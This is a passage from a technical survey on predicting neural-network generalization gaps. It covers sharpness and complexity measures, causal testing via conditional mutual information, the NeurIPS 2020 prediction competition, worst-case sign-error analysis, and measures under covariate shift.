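*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests pairs of measures, one of sharpness and one of complexity, following the suggestion of Neyshabur and colleagues that sharpness needs to be combined with another measure. It groups networks that share a dataset, an architecture and a training algorithm, and keeps only those with a small enough training loss. The paper scores a pair by how often the gaps violate the expected order, and also by how well a linear formula in the two measures fits the gaps. Unlike ranking,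 the second score tests numerical prediction and requires fitted constants. As a check, the paper repeats the analysis on networks pooled from several sources.

### Transformers and language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were smaller than those in production, and they studied only convolutional networks and no language tasks. Today's language models are transformers, usually trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer.

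*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tests measures on GPT-2 transformers trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The networks differ in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimizer (plain SGD, SGD with momentum, or AdamW). The paper correlates each measure with the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. Ordinary sharpness was unreliable. Under AdamW, for example, it had a strong negative correlation with the gaps, so sharper networks tended to have smaller ones. SD, a measure introduced in the paper, did better. In the paper's other experiments, SD performed about as well as, or better than, a rival that uses the whole training trajectory, even when SD used only the weights from the current epoch.

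This reverses the most encouraging finding of 2019, in the setting closest to current practice. The evidence covers only one architecture and one small dataset, and the new measure's advantage was reported in the paper that introduced it, so it is too early to conclude that sharpness always fails on language models. But the sharpness scores from convolutional networks clearly can't be assumed to hold for transformers without new tests.

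## Whether a measure causes the gap or only accompanies it

A good rank correlation shows that a measure and the generalization gap move together, but it doesn't show why. If low sharpness makes the gap small, training methods that lower sharpness are worth looking for, but they may not reduce the gap if low sharpness and small gaps only share a cause.

### Link or by-product

Suppose deeper networks have both lower sharpness and smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two causal explanations. Depth may lower sharpness, which in turn shrinks the gap. Or depth may lower sharpness and separately shrink the gap, in which case changing sharpness alone would not affect the gap.

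$$\text{link: depth}\to\text{sharpness}\to\text{gap}\qquad\qquad \text{by-product: sharpness}\leftarrow\text{depth}\to\text{gap}$$

The networks could have the same sharpness values and the same gaps whether sharpness causes the gap or is only a by-product, so τ cannot distinguish the two cases. Ψ has the same limitation. Its score for depth compares networks that differ only in depth, and if sharpness is a by-product, the change in depth is what makes sharpness and the gap change together.

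An experiment that changed only sharpness would show whether sharpness causes the gap, but researchers can't set sharpness directly as they can batch size. It results from the interaction of the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers can instead hold some hyperparameters fixed and check whether sharpness still correlates with the gap among networks that share those values. If sharpness is only a by-product of depth, it should not help predict the gap among networks of equal depth.

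### The conditional mutual information score

Jiang and colleagues turned this check into a number. They adapted an algorithm that Verma and Pearl published in 1991 for inferring causal diagrams from data. The algorithm starts with a connection between every two quantities. It removes a connection if the two quantities become independent once some set of other quantities is fixed. Testing the connection between a measure and the gap takes five steps:

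1. For every pair of networks, record whether the measure is higher or lower in one than in the other, and do the same for the gap. As with τ, only the signs matter.
2. Choose up to two hyperparameters, such as depth and learning rate, and sort the networks into groups with the same values of both. Compare networks only within a group.
3. In each group, count how often each of the four combinations of signs occurs. From these counts, compute the mutual information, which is how much the measure's sign reveals about the gap's sign, and average it over the groups.
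4. Divide by the entropy of the gap's sign, which is the most that anything could reveal about it. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat this for every choice of zero, one or two hyperparameters, and keep the lowest result.

If $S$ is the set of chosen hyperparameters, $u$ a combination of their values, $a$ the sign for the measure and $b$ the sign for the gap, then

$$I(S)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_{a,b=\pm1}p(a,b\mid u)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b\mid u)}{p(a\mid u)\,p(b\mid u)},\qquad \text{score}=\min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(S)}{H(S)}$$

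where $H(S)$ is the entropy of the gap's sign, averaged over the same groups.

In the six-network example from the previous section, the measure orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly. With no hyperparameter fixed, the signs therefore agree 80% of the time. Counting each pair in both directions makes the gap's sign positive half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, and

$$I=0.8\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}+0.2\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx 0.28$$

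With the batch size fixed, the measure always gives the right order, and the result is 1. With the depth fixed, it always gives the wrong order, but the result is again 1, because an order that is always wrong can be reversed and is therefore as informative as one that is always right. The final score is the minimum, 0.28.

The value of 1 at fixed depth means even less than it seems to, because each depth has only two networks and any measure that differs between them scores 1, including a random number. The score means little unless the groups are large, which is one reason to fix only two hyperparameters at a time. Fixing all of them would leave one network in each group and nothing to compare. The other reason is computing time, though *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) fixes three (depth, learning rate and batch size) for ResNets,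 whose design lets signals skip layers.

### What a high score leaves open

The procedure relies on Jiang and colleagues' stated assumption that hyperparameters affect the gap only by changing some measure. In a broad sense this is almost harmless, since the learning rate can affect a finished network's errors only through the weights it helped to produce, and any function of those weights can be called a measure. But the measure being tested may not be the one through which the hyperparameters act. Fixing two hyperparameters rules out only those two as a common cause of the measure and the gap, so any of the others could still be one.

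A measure can earn a positive score without causing the gap. Consider one that adds up three rules of thumb and is lower for networks with more dropout, more layers and a higher learning rate. If any two of these hyperparameters are fixed, the third still varies and still predicts the gap. The sum would therefore earn a positive score, although nobody would consider it a cause in its own right. Jiang and colleagues expect that conditioning on more hyperparameters would capture the causal relationship better.

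The table gives results for their CIFAR-10 networks. The two middle columns show the normalized mutual information after fixing one hyperparameter, and the last column shows the final score.

| Measure | τ | Batch size fixed | Depth fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
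| Final gradient noise | 0.311 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| Oracle, 5 points of noise | 0.438 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.714 | 0.408 | 0.361 | 0.164 |

The score partly works as intended. The number of weights scores zero, because networks of equal depth and width have equally many weights. The path norm loses more than two thirds of its information once depth is fixed, which supports the suspicion that much of its τ came from depth. Final gradient noise has a lower τ than the path norm but a higher score. Magnitude-aware sharpness scores highest among the real measures, slightly above the oracle with 5 points of noise.

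The spectral bound comes second among the real measures and first among the norms, although it ranked networks the wrong way round on all seven hyperparameters. The score counts a reversed order as much as a correct one, as in the six-network example. According to Jiang and colleagues, most of the bound's predictive power comes from depth. A reader who saw only this column would take the spectral bound for one of the most promising measures, so the score should be reported with a signed correlation such as Ψ.

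The oracle reveals another weakness in the test. It has the highest score in the table, even though the gap determines its value rather than the reverse. Any rough estimate of test error will score well for the same reason, whether or not changing that estimate would change the error.

### A valid bound on something that is not a cause

Jiang and colleagues regard a proven bound as good evidence that a measure causes the gap, if the bound is tight enough to be informative about real networks. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example using the support vector machine from the first section, which is simple enough to analyze fully. In this example, even a valid bound would be poor evidence of causation.

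The classifier has a vector of weights $w$, one for each input. It assigns an example $x$ to one of two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, according to the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, the weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every sign unchanged. To pick one vector from the many that give the same answers, the training rule takes

$$\text{the smallest } \lVert w\rVert^2 \text{ such that } y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i$$

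The norm of the result is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. If that distance is 2, the norm is 0.5, and if it is 0.1, the norm is 10.

The best explanation of why this classifier generalizes depends on how the number of inputs compares with the number of examples. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the VC dimension is enough, and the details of the training rule don't matter. If there are far more inputs than examples and the classifier still does equally well, the VC dimension can't explain why, but the bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs can. Suppose that some vector $w_*$ separates all possible examples with $y\langle w_*,x\rangle\ge1$, and that no example is longer than $\rho$. Then the bound on the error on new data depends on $\rho\lVert w_*\rVert$ and the number of training examples. The product $\rho\lVert w_*\rVert$ is small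 when the two classes lie far apart relative to the spread of the data, so this bound explains generalization by a property of the data.

We don't know $w_*$, because it depends on all the examples that the source could produce. But a similar theorem uses the norm of the learned weights instead, which we can compute. Doubling or halving the weights after training changes neither the predictions nor the error, but doubling them increases the bound and halving them decreases it. The halved weights violate the theorem's condition, so their bound may be too low to hold. The norm is therefore a result of applying this training rule to these data, not a cause of the error, and it carries information about the error only when the rule produced it.

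Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring measures to be causal might exclude some that predict well across a useful range of situations. For example, among classifiers trained with the standard rule, a small norm is a sound reason to expect a small error, and a proof supports this.

The opposing view, which motivates the conditional independence test, is that a measure explains generalization only if changing it changes the gap. Someone who relied on the bound and shrank the weights after training would not reduce the gap, and a theory that predicts benefits from useless changes is incomplete. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that bounds of this kind cannot explain what happens under changes that break the correlation. They suggest finding where a theory fails and using those failures to look for a more general one.

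For support vector machines, the distance between the classes explains the low error, and the learned norm is a way to estimate that distance. The causal view correctly identifies the distance as the explanation, but the norm is still useful because it is the quantity we can compute. For deep networks, nobody has identified the counterpart of the distance, so it's harder to tell whether a measure that fails a causal test is worthless or a useful stand-in for something else. Robust prediction, the subject of the next section, requires a measure to keep working across a chosen set of changes, which is a weaker demand than causality.

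### The 2020 competition

A public contest at NeurIPS 2020, "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning", ranked entries by the conditional mutual information score. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which had to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organizers ran the code on their own servers, without internet access and with a time limit of about five minutes per network.

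The networks came in eight collections, called tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Entrants could download the 150 networks in Tasks 1 and 2. They never saw the networks in Tasks 4 and 5 but received scores on them during the contest. Tasks 6 to 9 stayed hidden until the end, and only these decided the entrants' ranking. All the networks were convolutional image classifiers with training accuracy near 100%, so ranking them by gap was almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) notes.

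In their call for entries, Jiang and colleagues noted that many measures work on only one dataset or follow only one kind of hyperparameter change, such as depth. These were the failures they most wanted to avoid, so they averaged the score over several datasets and took the minimum over sets of fixed hyperparameters. They also provided a weak baseline, the VC dimension, and a strong one, the true gap with added noise.

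#### The winning entries

The table shows the top three of 24 entries, with the scores on the final tasks multiplied by 100, as is usual for this contest.

| Place | Team | Measure | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpex | Class separation inside the network × errors on blended images | 22.92 |
| 2 | Always Generalize | Changes in prediction when images are altered | 10.16 |
| 3 | BrAIn | Links between classes in a graph of similar images | 9.99 |

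A score of 23 corresponds to ordering about 77% of pairs correctly within the groups, and a score of 10 to about 68%. A measure that orders the same share of pairs wrongly gets the same score.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the entry by their team, Interpex. Half of their measure is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within each class with the distance between classes, using a hidden layer's representations of the training images. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the ratio is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the centres are only 2 apart, it is 1. A high index means that the classes are poorly separated, which should accompany a large generalization gap.

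The other half averages two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and checks whether the network still recognizes the class. The technique comes from *mixup*, a training method that blends images of any classes. Natekar and Sharma kept to one class because networks that never trained on blends tend to fail on blends of different classes, however well they generalize. Wrong labels also affect the measure, since a network that memorized a mislabelled picture will probably misclassify its blends.

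The runners-up were Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), with *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They altered training images, for example by flipping, cropping or brightening them, and added a penalty to the network's score whenever its answer changed. The penalties, set by trial and error, were larger for mild alterations than for drastic ones, because a network that fails on a mirror image has probably learned something fragile. If the answer stayed the same, they added the change in the network's confidence instead.

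Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020) placed third with *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*. They also blended training images, then linked each one to the image with the most similar representation near the end of the network. Their measure is the total strength of the links between different classes.

#### From public to hidden tasks

Results on the available tasks did not predict the final ranking well. Natekar and Sharma reported scores on all eight tasks for the three measures they entered. The two that did not win were based on margins, one computed on altered images and the other on blended images.

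| Task and images | Separation × blends | Margin, altered images | Margin, blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 5.73 | 1.11 |
| 2: SVHN | 32.05 | 44.60 | 47.33 |
| 4: CINIC-10 | 31.79 | 47.22 | 43.22 |
| 5: CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 15.92 | 22.82 | 34.57 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers | 43.99 | 8.67 | 11.46 |
| 7: Oxford Pets | 12.59 | 11.97 | 21.98 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST | 9.24 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
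| 9: CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 25.86 | 15.25 | 20.78 |

On Tasks 4 and 5, the measure that eventually won the contest averaged 23.9, while the two margin measures averaged 35.0 and 38.9. On the final tasks, the winner scored 22.9 and the margin measures scored 9.3 and 13.9. The winner had also scored zero on Task 1. Someone choosing among the three by their scores during the contest would have picked one of the losing margin measures.

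Other teams' scores dropped more. Aithal and colleagues reported that their best public entry scored 41.8 on the public tasks and 10.6 on the hidden ones. One measure that Lassance and colleagues tried fell from 32.6 on the public tasks to 0.37 on Tasks 4 and 5. They then added the blended images and simplified the measure, which gave 11.2 and 13.0, a lower public score but a more stable result. They also noted that the final tasks had more classes, up to 102 for the flowers, which made every entry slower to compute and forced them to use a single graph.

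Tuning explains some of this. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, tried all 2,187 ways of adding, reversing or omitting each of seven simple quantities and kept the combination that did best on the tasks provided. They finished eighth. With so many candidates and only 150 networks, some combinations will do well by luck. But even without heavy tuning, different tasks seem to favour different measures, as *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) concludes from its own results.

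Chance affects the scores too. Task 9 has five hyperparameters with two values each, so fixing two of them divides its 32 combinations into groups of eight networks. In such a group, a measure unrelated to the gap has a τ with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Because the score ignores the sign of τ, such a measure scores about 6 out of 100 on average instead of 0. Taking the minimum over many choices of which hyperparameters to fix lowers this to perhaps 1 or 2. The lowest scores in the table may therefore be no better than random, and the 0.17-point difference between second and third place is not meaningful. The winner's lead is much larger, though nearly half of its total came from the flowers dataset.

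### Later work on the competition's networks

The organizers released all the networks after the contest. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) used them to test whether synthetic images can serve as a test set. For each task, it trained a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce new images resembling its training data, and used it to generate a labelled set of images. A classifier's error on these images was then the estimate of its error on real ones. On the tasks that use CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, this method beat all three winning teams by a large margin.

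In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton and two colleagues call the method practically useful but object that it doesn't link any characteristic of the network to its ability to generalize. The same objection applies, less strongly, to errors on blended or altered images. Training a network on blends until it handles them well, for example, can fool such a check without improving the network. So a score designed to find causes was highest for something close to a test-set estimate, as it was for the noisy oracle in 2019. This is still a success if the aim is to choose between networks without setting aside labelled data for a test set.

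Margins, the distances to the boundary where a network's decision changes, are closer to a property that might explain generalization. Mouton studied when margins predict the gap on these networks, measuring them in the image and in the network's internal representation. Distances measured in the image usually predicted the gap badly. A small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is often a faint pattern that no real photograph would contain. Such changes fool networks and are invisible to people, but they help little in predicting errors on ordinary new images.

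Mouton's remedy, the *constrained margin*, searches for the boundary only along the principal components of the training images, the directions in which they differ most from one another. The distance to it then reflects how much an image would have to change in a realistic way before the network's prediction changed. This measure was generally more predictive than the other margin measures, and it outperformed the other recent measures that Mouton compared on the competition's tasks. Besides the competition's score, Mouton computed τ and the per-hyperparameter coefficients, which would have revealed a measure with the wrong sign. All the networks were small image classifiers with at most 12 layers.

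## Worst-case failures behind a good average

τ, Ψ and the competition's score each summarize many comparisons of networks in one number, which can hide a consistent failure. Dziugaite and colleagues proposed judging measures by their worst results instead. They applied this test to 24 measures, and all 24 failed.

### The argument for the worst case

Their argument can be laid out in steps:

1. A measure stands for a theory of generalization, and its values are the theory's predictions.
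2. A theory should predict reasonably well in every situation within its intended range.
3. An average over that range can look good even if the predictions are wrong in part of it.
4. Researchers should therefore judge a measure by its worst result within the range, not by its mean.

The third step is arithmetic. The second is more open to dispute, because somebody has to choose the range. Dziugaite and colleagues expect a measure to work in every situation within a carefully chosen family. Requiring it to work under every possible change would come close to requiring that it cause the gap. The norm of a support vector machine, for example, predicts the error only if nobody rescales the weights after training, so a theory based on the norm can exclude rescaling from its range.

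### Environments and sign-errors

In the main experiments, an *environment* is a pair of training set-ups that differ in one setting. For example, one set-up might have two blocks of layers and the other three, with the same width, learning rate, dataset and number of training examples. Training each set-up several times with different random seeds gives slightly different networks, so an environment contains many pairs of networks.

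The *sign-error* of a measure in environment $e$ is the probability that the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap:

$$\mathrm{SE}(e)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\,\big]$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the gaps of the two networks, $C$ and $C'$ are their values of the measure, and the average runs over random seeds. If the measure and the gap move in the same direction, the product of signs is 1 and the pair contributes 0; if they move in opposite directions, it contributes 1. If the measure doesn't change, the pair contributes ½, the same as guessing. The number of weights therefore has a sign-error of ½ in every environment that changes only the learning rate.

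The *robust sign-error* is the largest sign-error over a family $\mathcal F$ of environments:

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal F}\ \mathrm{SE}(e)$$

A robust sign-error of 0 means the measure is always right. A value below ½ means it is right more often than not in every environment. The measure from the six-network example has a robust sign-error of 1 because it is wrong for every change of batch size.

Ψ converts to the average sign-error as (1 − Ψ)/2, so magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure of 2019, was wrong about 24% of the time when one setting changed. The two scores summarize the same comparisons differently. Both also ignore how much a measure changes, which Zhang and Louis point out as a limitation of the large comparisons.

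### The experiment

Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same general design as in the 2019 study, varying five settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | five values from 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Depth | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks of three layers |
| Width | 200, 250, 300, 350 or 400 channels |
| Training examples | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 or SVHN |

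The grid has 1,000 combinations, each run with ten random seeds. Of the 10,000 training runs, 300 failed to reach the required training loss and accuracy. All the networks were trained using SGD with momentum, without dropout, weight decay or data augmentation, and training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01.

Each environment has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. If one counts each change in both directions (from two blocks to three, and from three to two), the grid contains 16,000 environments, which gives the 1.6 million pairs the study reports.

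The 24 measures were adapted from the 2019 study. The main change was to divide each by the number of training examples and take the square root, because the original versions did not account for training set size.

#### Filtering out noise

If two networks have nearly the same gap, a finite test set may order them wrongly, and a correct prediction would then count as a mistake. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore calculated a lower limit on the probability that the measured order is the true one:

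$$\chi=\left(1-2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}\right)^2,\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac12\,\lvert\hat G-\hat G'\rvert$$

where $\hat G$ and $\hat G'$ are the measured gaps and $n$ is the number of test images, here 10,000. They dropped every pair with χ of 0.5 or less and gave each remaining pair a weight proportional to χ − 0.5. They also dropped any environment in which the remaining weights amounted to fewer than 12 equally weighted pairs.

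With 10,000 test images, the weight χ exceeds 0.5 only if the two gaps differ by at least about 2 percentage points, and it is almost at its maximum at 4 points. Without the filter, the average sign-error was higher for many measures, as expected if noise makes some comparisons unpredictable. The maximum sign-error hardly changed, so noise doesn't explain the worst failures.

The filter is stricter than a threshold of 0.5 suggests, because χ is only a lower bound on the probability. For two networks with about 10% test error, the sampling error of the difference is roughly 0.4 points, so a difference of 2 points is nearly five times the noise. The filter therefore removes many small differences that are real. This keeps measures from being penalized for failing to predict noise, but the study can't show whether they predict differences smaller than 2 points.

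### Where the measures fail

Each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair that counted, so all of them have a robust sign-error of 1, worse than a coin flip. Some measures still did well in most environments, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at the sign-errors for each setting separately.

Training-set size was the easiest. More examples usually mean a smaller gap, and most measures predicted this. It may seem that they had to, since each measure has the form

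$$\sqrt{c/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples. But $c$ comes from the trained network and can grow with $m$. If the number of examples doubles and $c$ triples, the measure rises by 22% while the gap shrinks. This happened to some measures based on the product of the layers' norms, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had reported the same problem in 2019, in a study designed to look for it. The worst-case search found it automatically, while the average sign-errors for training-set size were usually low and could have hidden it.

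Depth was much harder. Many measures failed in most of the depth environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, but every measure had a robust sign-error of 1. One of the PAC-Bayes measures is based on how much random noise, scaled to the size of each weight, the network can tolerate before its training error passes 10%. It did well when depth changed from three blocks to four, showed some promise from three to six, and failed completely from four to five. The noise filter removed all the environments for the change from five to six. Almost all of this measure's failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

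Width gave the least information. Of the 4,000 width environments, only 328 (8.2%) passed the noise filter, and in those, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. All the networks had far more weights than they needed, so making them wider barely changed the gap. A reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues asked why it had not tested a broader range of widths to avoid this problem. The question is fair, since even the narrowest networks had 200 channels. The results are weak evidence of how the measures would do in smaller networks, where width might matter more.

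For changes of learning rate, measures based on norms did better than the others.

#### One dataset at a time

The failures were less widespread on SVHN alone. Every measure still had a robust sign-error of 1, but many had a low sign-error in about 90% of environments, and some, including the path norm, had no sign-error for any change of depth.

One PAC-Bayes bound, based on the size of the weights, shows how specific the remaining failures can be. On SVHN, its sign-error exceeded 0.01 in only ten depth environments, all with wide networks (350 or 400 channels), the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. It also exceeded 0.01 in 16 width environments, all with two-block networks, higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 examples. These results suggest where the bound can be trusted, at least on SVHN, and where a theorist might look for what it fails to account for.

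#### Predicting the size of the gap

A ranking doesn't show how large a gap will be. For a second test, Dziugaite and colleagues treated each of the 1,000 set-ups as an environment and asked whether one straight line could convert a measure's values into gaps in all of them:

$$\min_{a\ge0,\,b}\ \max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[(aC+b-G)^2\big]$$

The slope $a$ and the constant $b$ were chosen to minimize the worst environment's error. For comparison, a constant was also fitted alone, without the measure.

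Many measures beat the constant, so they carry some information about the gap's size that holds across all the set-ups. The best included versions of the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness. The measures had similar average errors, but their worst-case errors differed more. The worst case therefore helped to compare measures here, whereas in the ranking test all 24 had the same worst-case score.

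### Why the averages differ from the 2019 study

Even the average sign-errors in this study differ from those Jiang and colleagues reported in 2019. On CIFAR-10, no measure in this study did much better than chance when depth changed. In the 2019 results, the path norm and magnitude-aware sharpness had average sign-errors of only about 3% and 9% for changes in depth.

Dziugaite and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues. Their main results pool CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which Jiang and colleagues analyzed separately. They also filter out noise, which changes the distribution of sign-errors considerably. Their networks omit dropout, which most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used, and have two to six blocks instead of two, four or eight. Doubling the depth may well affect the gap more clearly than adding one block.

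In both studies, the path norm and the flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures did well on average, and the spectral measures did badly. These patterns are more credible because they held across different networks, unlike the results on depth.

### Is the worst case too harsh?

One reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the method was "only poetically justified", by the idea that a theory is as strong as its weakest link, and asked for a formal explanation of why the worst case is the better quantity to examine. Another pointed out that the result depends on how finely one divides the environments, so the outcome might have been quite different with only two widths, for example.

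The second objection is sound, because a maximum can only stay the same or rise as environments are added, so a larger study will tend to make every measure look worse. Some measures also hardly vary between seeds. The number of weights doesn't vary at all, so its sign-error is 0, ½ or 1 in any environment, and a single environment with an error of 1 gives it the worst possible score.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Dziugaite and colleagues kept the same networks and measures but combined all the environments that make the same change, such as from two blocks to three, whatever the other settings were. Some measures, including the path norm divided by the margin, now had a robust sign-error well below 1. They conclude that averaging had hidden failures and that the finer division is the more relevant test. A critic could reply that a theory may be useful even if it fails for a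 few unusual combinations of settings.

The best defence of the method is that the family of environments is part of the claim. A measure can predict the effect of depth on SVHN without predicting the effect of every setting on both datasets. The robust sign-error over the whole grid is of little use for comparing measures, since all 24 scored 1. The breakdown into smaller families is more useful because it shows where a measure works.

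A third reviewer thought that the conditional mutual information score was already very similar, because it takes a minimum over sets of fixed hyperparameters. Dziugaite and colleagues answer that it still averages over the values of those hyperparameters. If a measure is informative for networks with two blocks and useless for networks with eight, the score averages the two results even when depth is fixed, while the robust sign-error would keep them separate.

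#### The right score depends on the use

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, reject both the average and the worst case as a general standard. They argue that how to score a measure depends on its intended use. They list seven criteria for a theory. Four concern predicting the effects of changing the data's complexity, the number of training examples, the architecture and the training algorithm. The other three are that the theory's predictions be close to the true error, easy to compute and backed by a proof.

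They suggest that someone searching for a good architecture may care most about differences between architectures, while someone deciding whether to collect more data may care most about the effect of training-set size. Judging the 2020 results by purpose is more useful than concluding that every measure failed. Many of the measures could help with the decision about data, since most of them got the effect of training-set size right. Few would help someone choose a depth, and the experiments did not adequately test whether any could help choose a width.

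This view lets researchers choose the application, which also makes it easy for them to pick one that suits a favorite measure. Stating the family of environments before looking at the results would limit that temptation.

### When the test images change

All these results assume that new images come from the same source as the training images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* drops that assumption. It trains networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tests them on two altered datasets with the same classes: CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly altered versions of each image. After a first screening by Ψ, it computes sign-errors and uses the measures to choose networks.

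The study covers three architectures: a simple network with three convolutional layers, a 32-layer ResNet, and a Network-in-Network (NiN) similar to the networks in the earlier studies. Across 12,975 completed runs, it compares 40 measures, including two families that the earlier comparisons left out. *Calibration* measures check whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. *Information criteria* are classical statistical scores that include a penalty for complexity, and the study uses only that penalty.

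#### Correlation

The table shows the average Ψ for each family of measures. "Clean" is the ordinary generalization gap, and "corrupted" is training accuracy minus accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Family | Simple, clean | Simple, corrupted | ResNet, clean | ResNet, corrupted | NiN, clean | NiN, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.101 | −0.016 | 0.172 |
| Gradients | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.108 | −0.086 | 0.237 |
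| Calibration | −0.005 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.092 | −0.016 | 0.355 |
| Information criteria | −0.031 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.062 | −0.085 | 0.133 |
| Norms and margins | −0.055 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.029 | −0.048 | −0.037 |
| Size and output | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.013 | −0.113 |

Most of these correlations are tiny. The highest score on clean images, 0.126, means that a typical sharpness measure orders about 56% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Each score is an average over a whole family, so some individual measures did better, but even the best reached only 0.194 on clean images, averaged over the three architectures.

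The most striking result is the calibration family's score of 0.355 on NiN, where it has no correlation with the clean gap. Someone who tested measures only on clean images would have discarded it. But it scores below 0.1 on the other two architectures, so it would be a mistake to treat calibration as a general predictor of robustness to corruption.

Part of the correlation with the gap comes from training accuracy, which is used to compute the gap. The correlations were generally weaker when the researchers instead used clean test accuracy minus corrupted test accuracy. For example, the correlation for sharpness fell from 0.190 to 0.092.

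#### Sign-errors

With the same kind of noise filter as in the 2020 study, the sign-errors for NiN on corrupted images depended strongly on which setting changed. When weight decay changed, many measures had low sign-errors, including the calibration measures and the information criteria. When the learning rate changed, many measures had average sign-errors close to or above 0.5, and some environments were much worse. NiN showed a similar pattern on the slightly altered pictures. So a measure with a good average Ψ might help somebody tuning weight decay but mislead somebody tuning the learning rate.

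#### Choosing a network

The last test is the closest to what a practitioner would do. For each of 26 groups of networks, the researchers used a measure to choose one network without looking at the damaged images, and then compared its gap with the smallest in the group. They scored each choice by its normalized regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{gap of the chosen network}-\text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap}-\text{smallest gap}}$$

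A regret of 0 means the network selected using the measure has the smallest gap in its group, and 1 means it has the largest. If the gaps in a group range from 20 to 40 points and the selected network has a gap of 23, the regret is 0.15.

The main analysis includes only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that they did not choose this threshold in advance. They also repeated the analysis without it, which gave 28 groups.

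| Basis for the choice | Regret, loss ≤ 0.01 | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the image | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
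| Distance from initial weights | 0.753 | 0.590 |

In the main analysis, the best measures had much less regret than a random choice. They also had slightly less regret than validation accuracy, the usual basis for choosing a network, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure, 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy). This suggests that a few measures can match a validation set of 10,000 labelled images. Distance from the initial weights did much worse than a random choice, consistent with its negative Ψ in 2019.

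This ranking differs from what one would expect from the correlation results. On NiN, for example, the calibration family had the highest Ψ on corrupted images, but calibration error ranked below several sharpness measures in the overall choice of networks.

#### The smallest gap may belong to a worse network

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* warns that choosing the network with the smallest generalization gap can mean choosing a less accurate one, whether or not the test images are damaged.

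How much this matters depends on the loss threshold. A wrongly classified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of at most 0.01 therefore allows at most about 1.4% training errors. Among networks that meet this threshold, the one with the smallest gap can be at most about 1.4 points less accurate on damaged images than the most accurate one, so the warning matters little in the main analysis.

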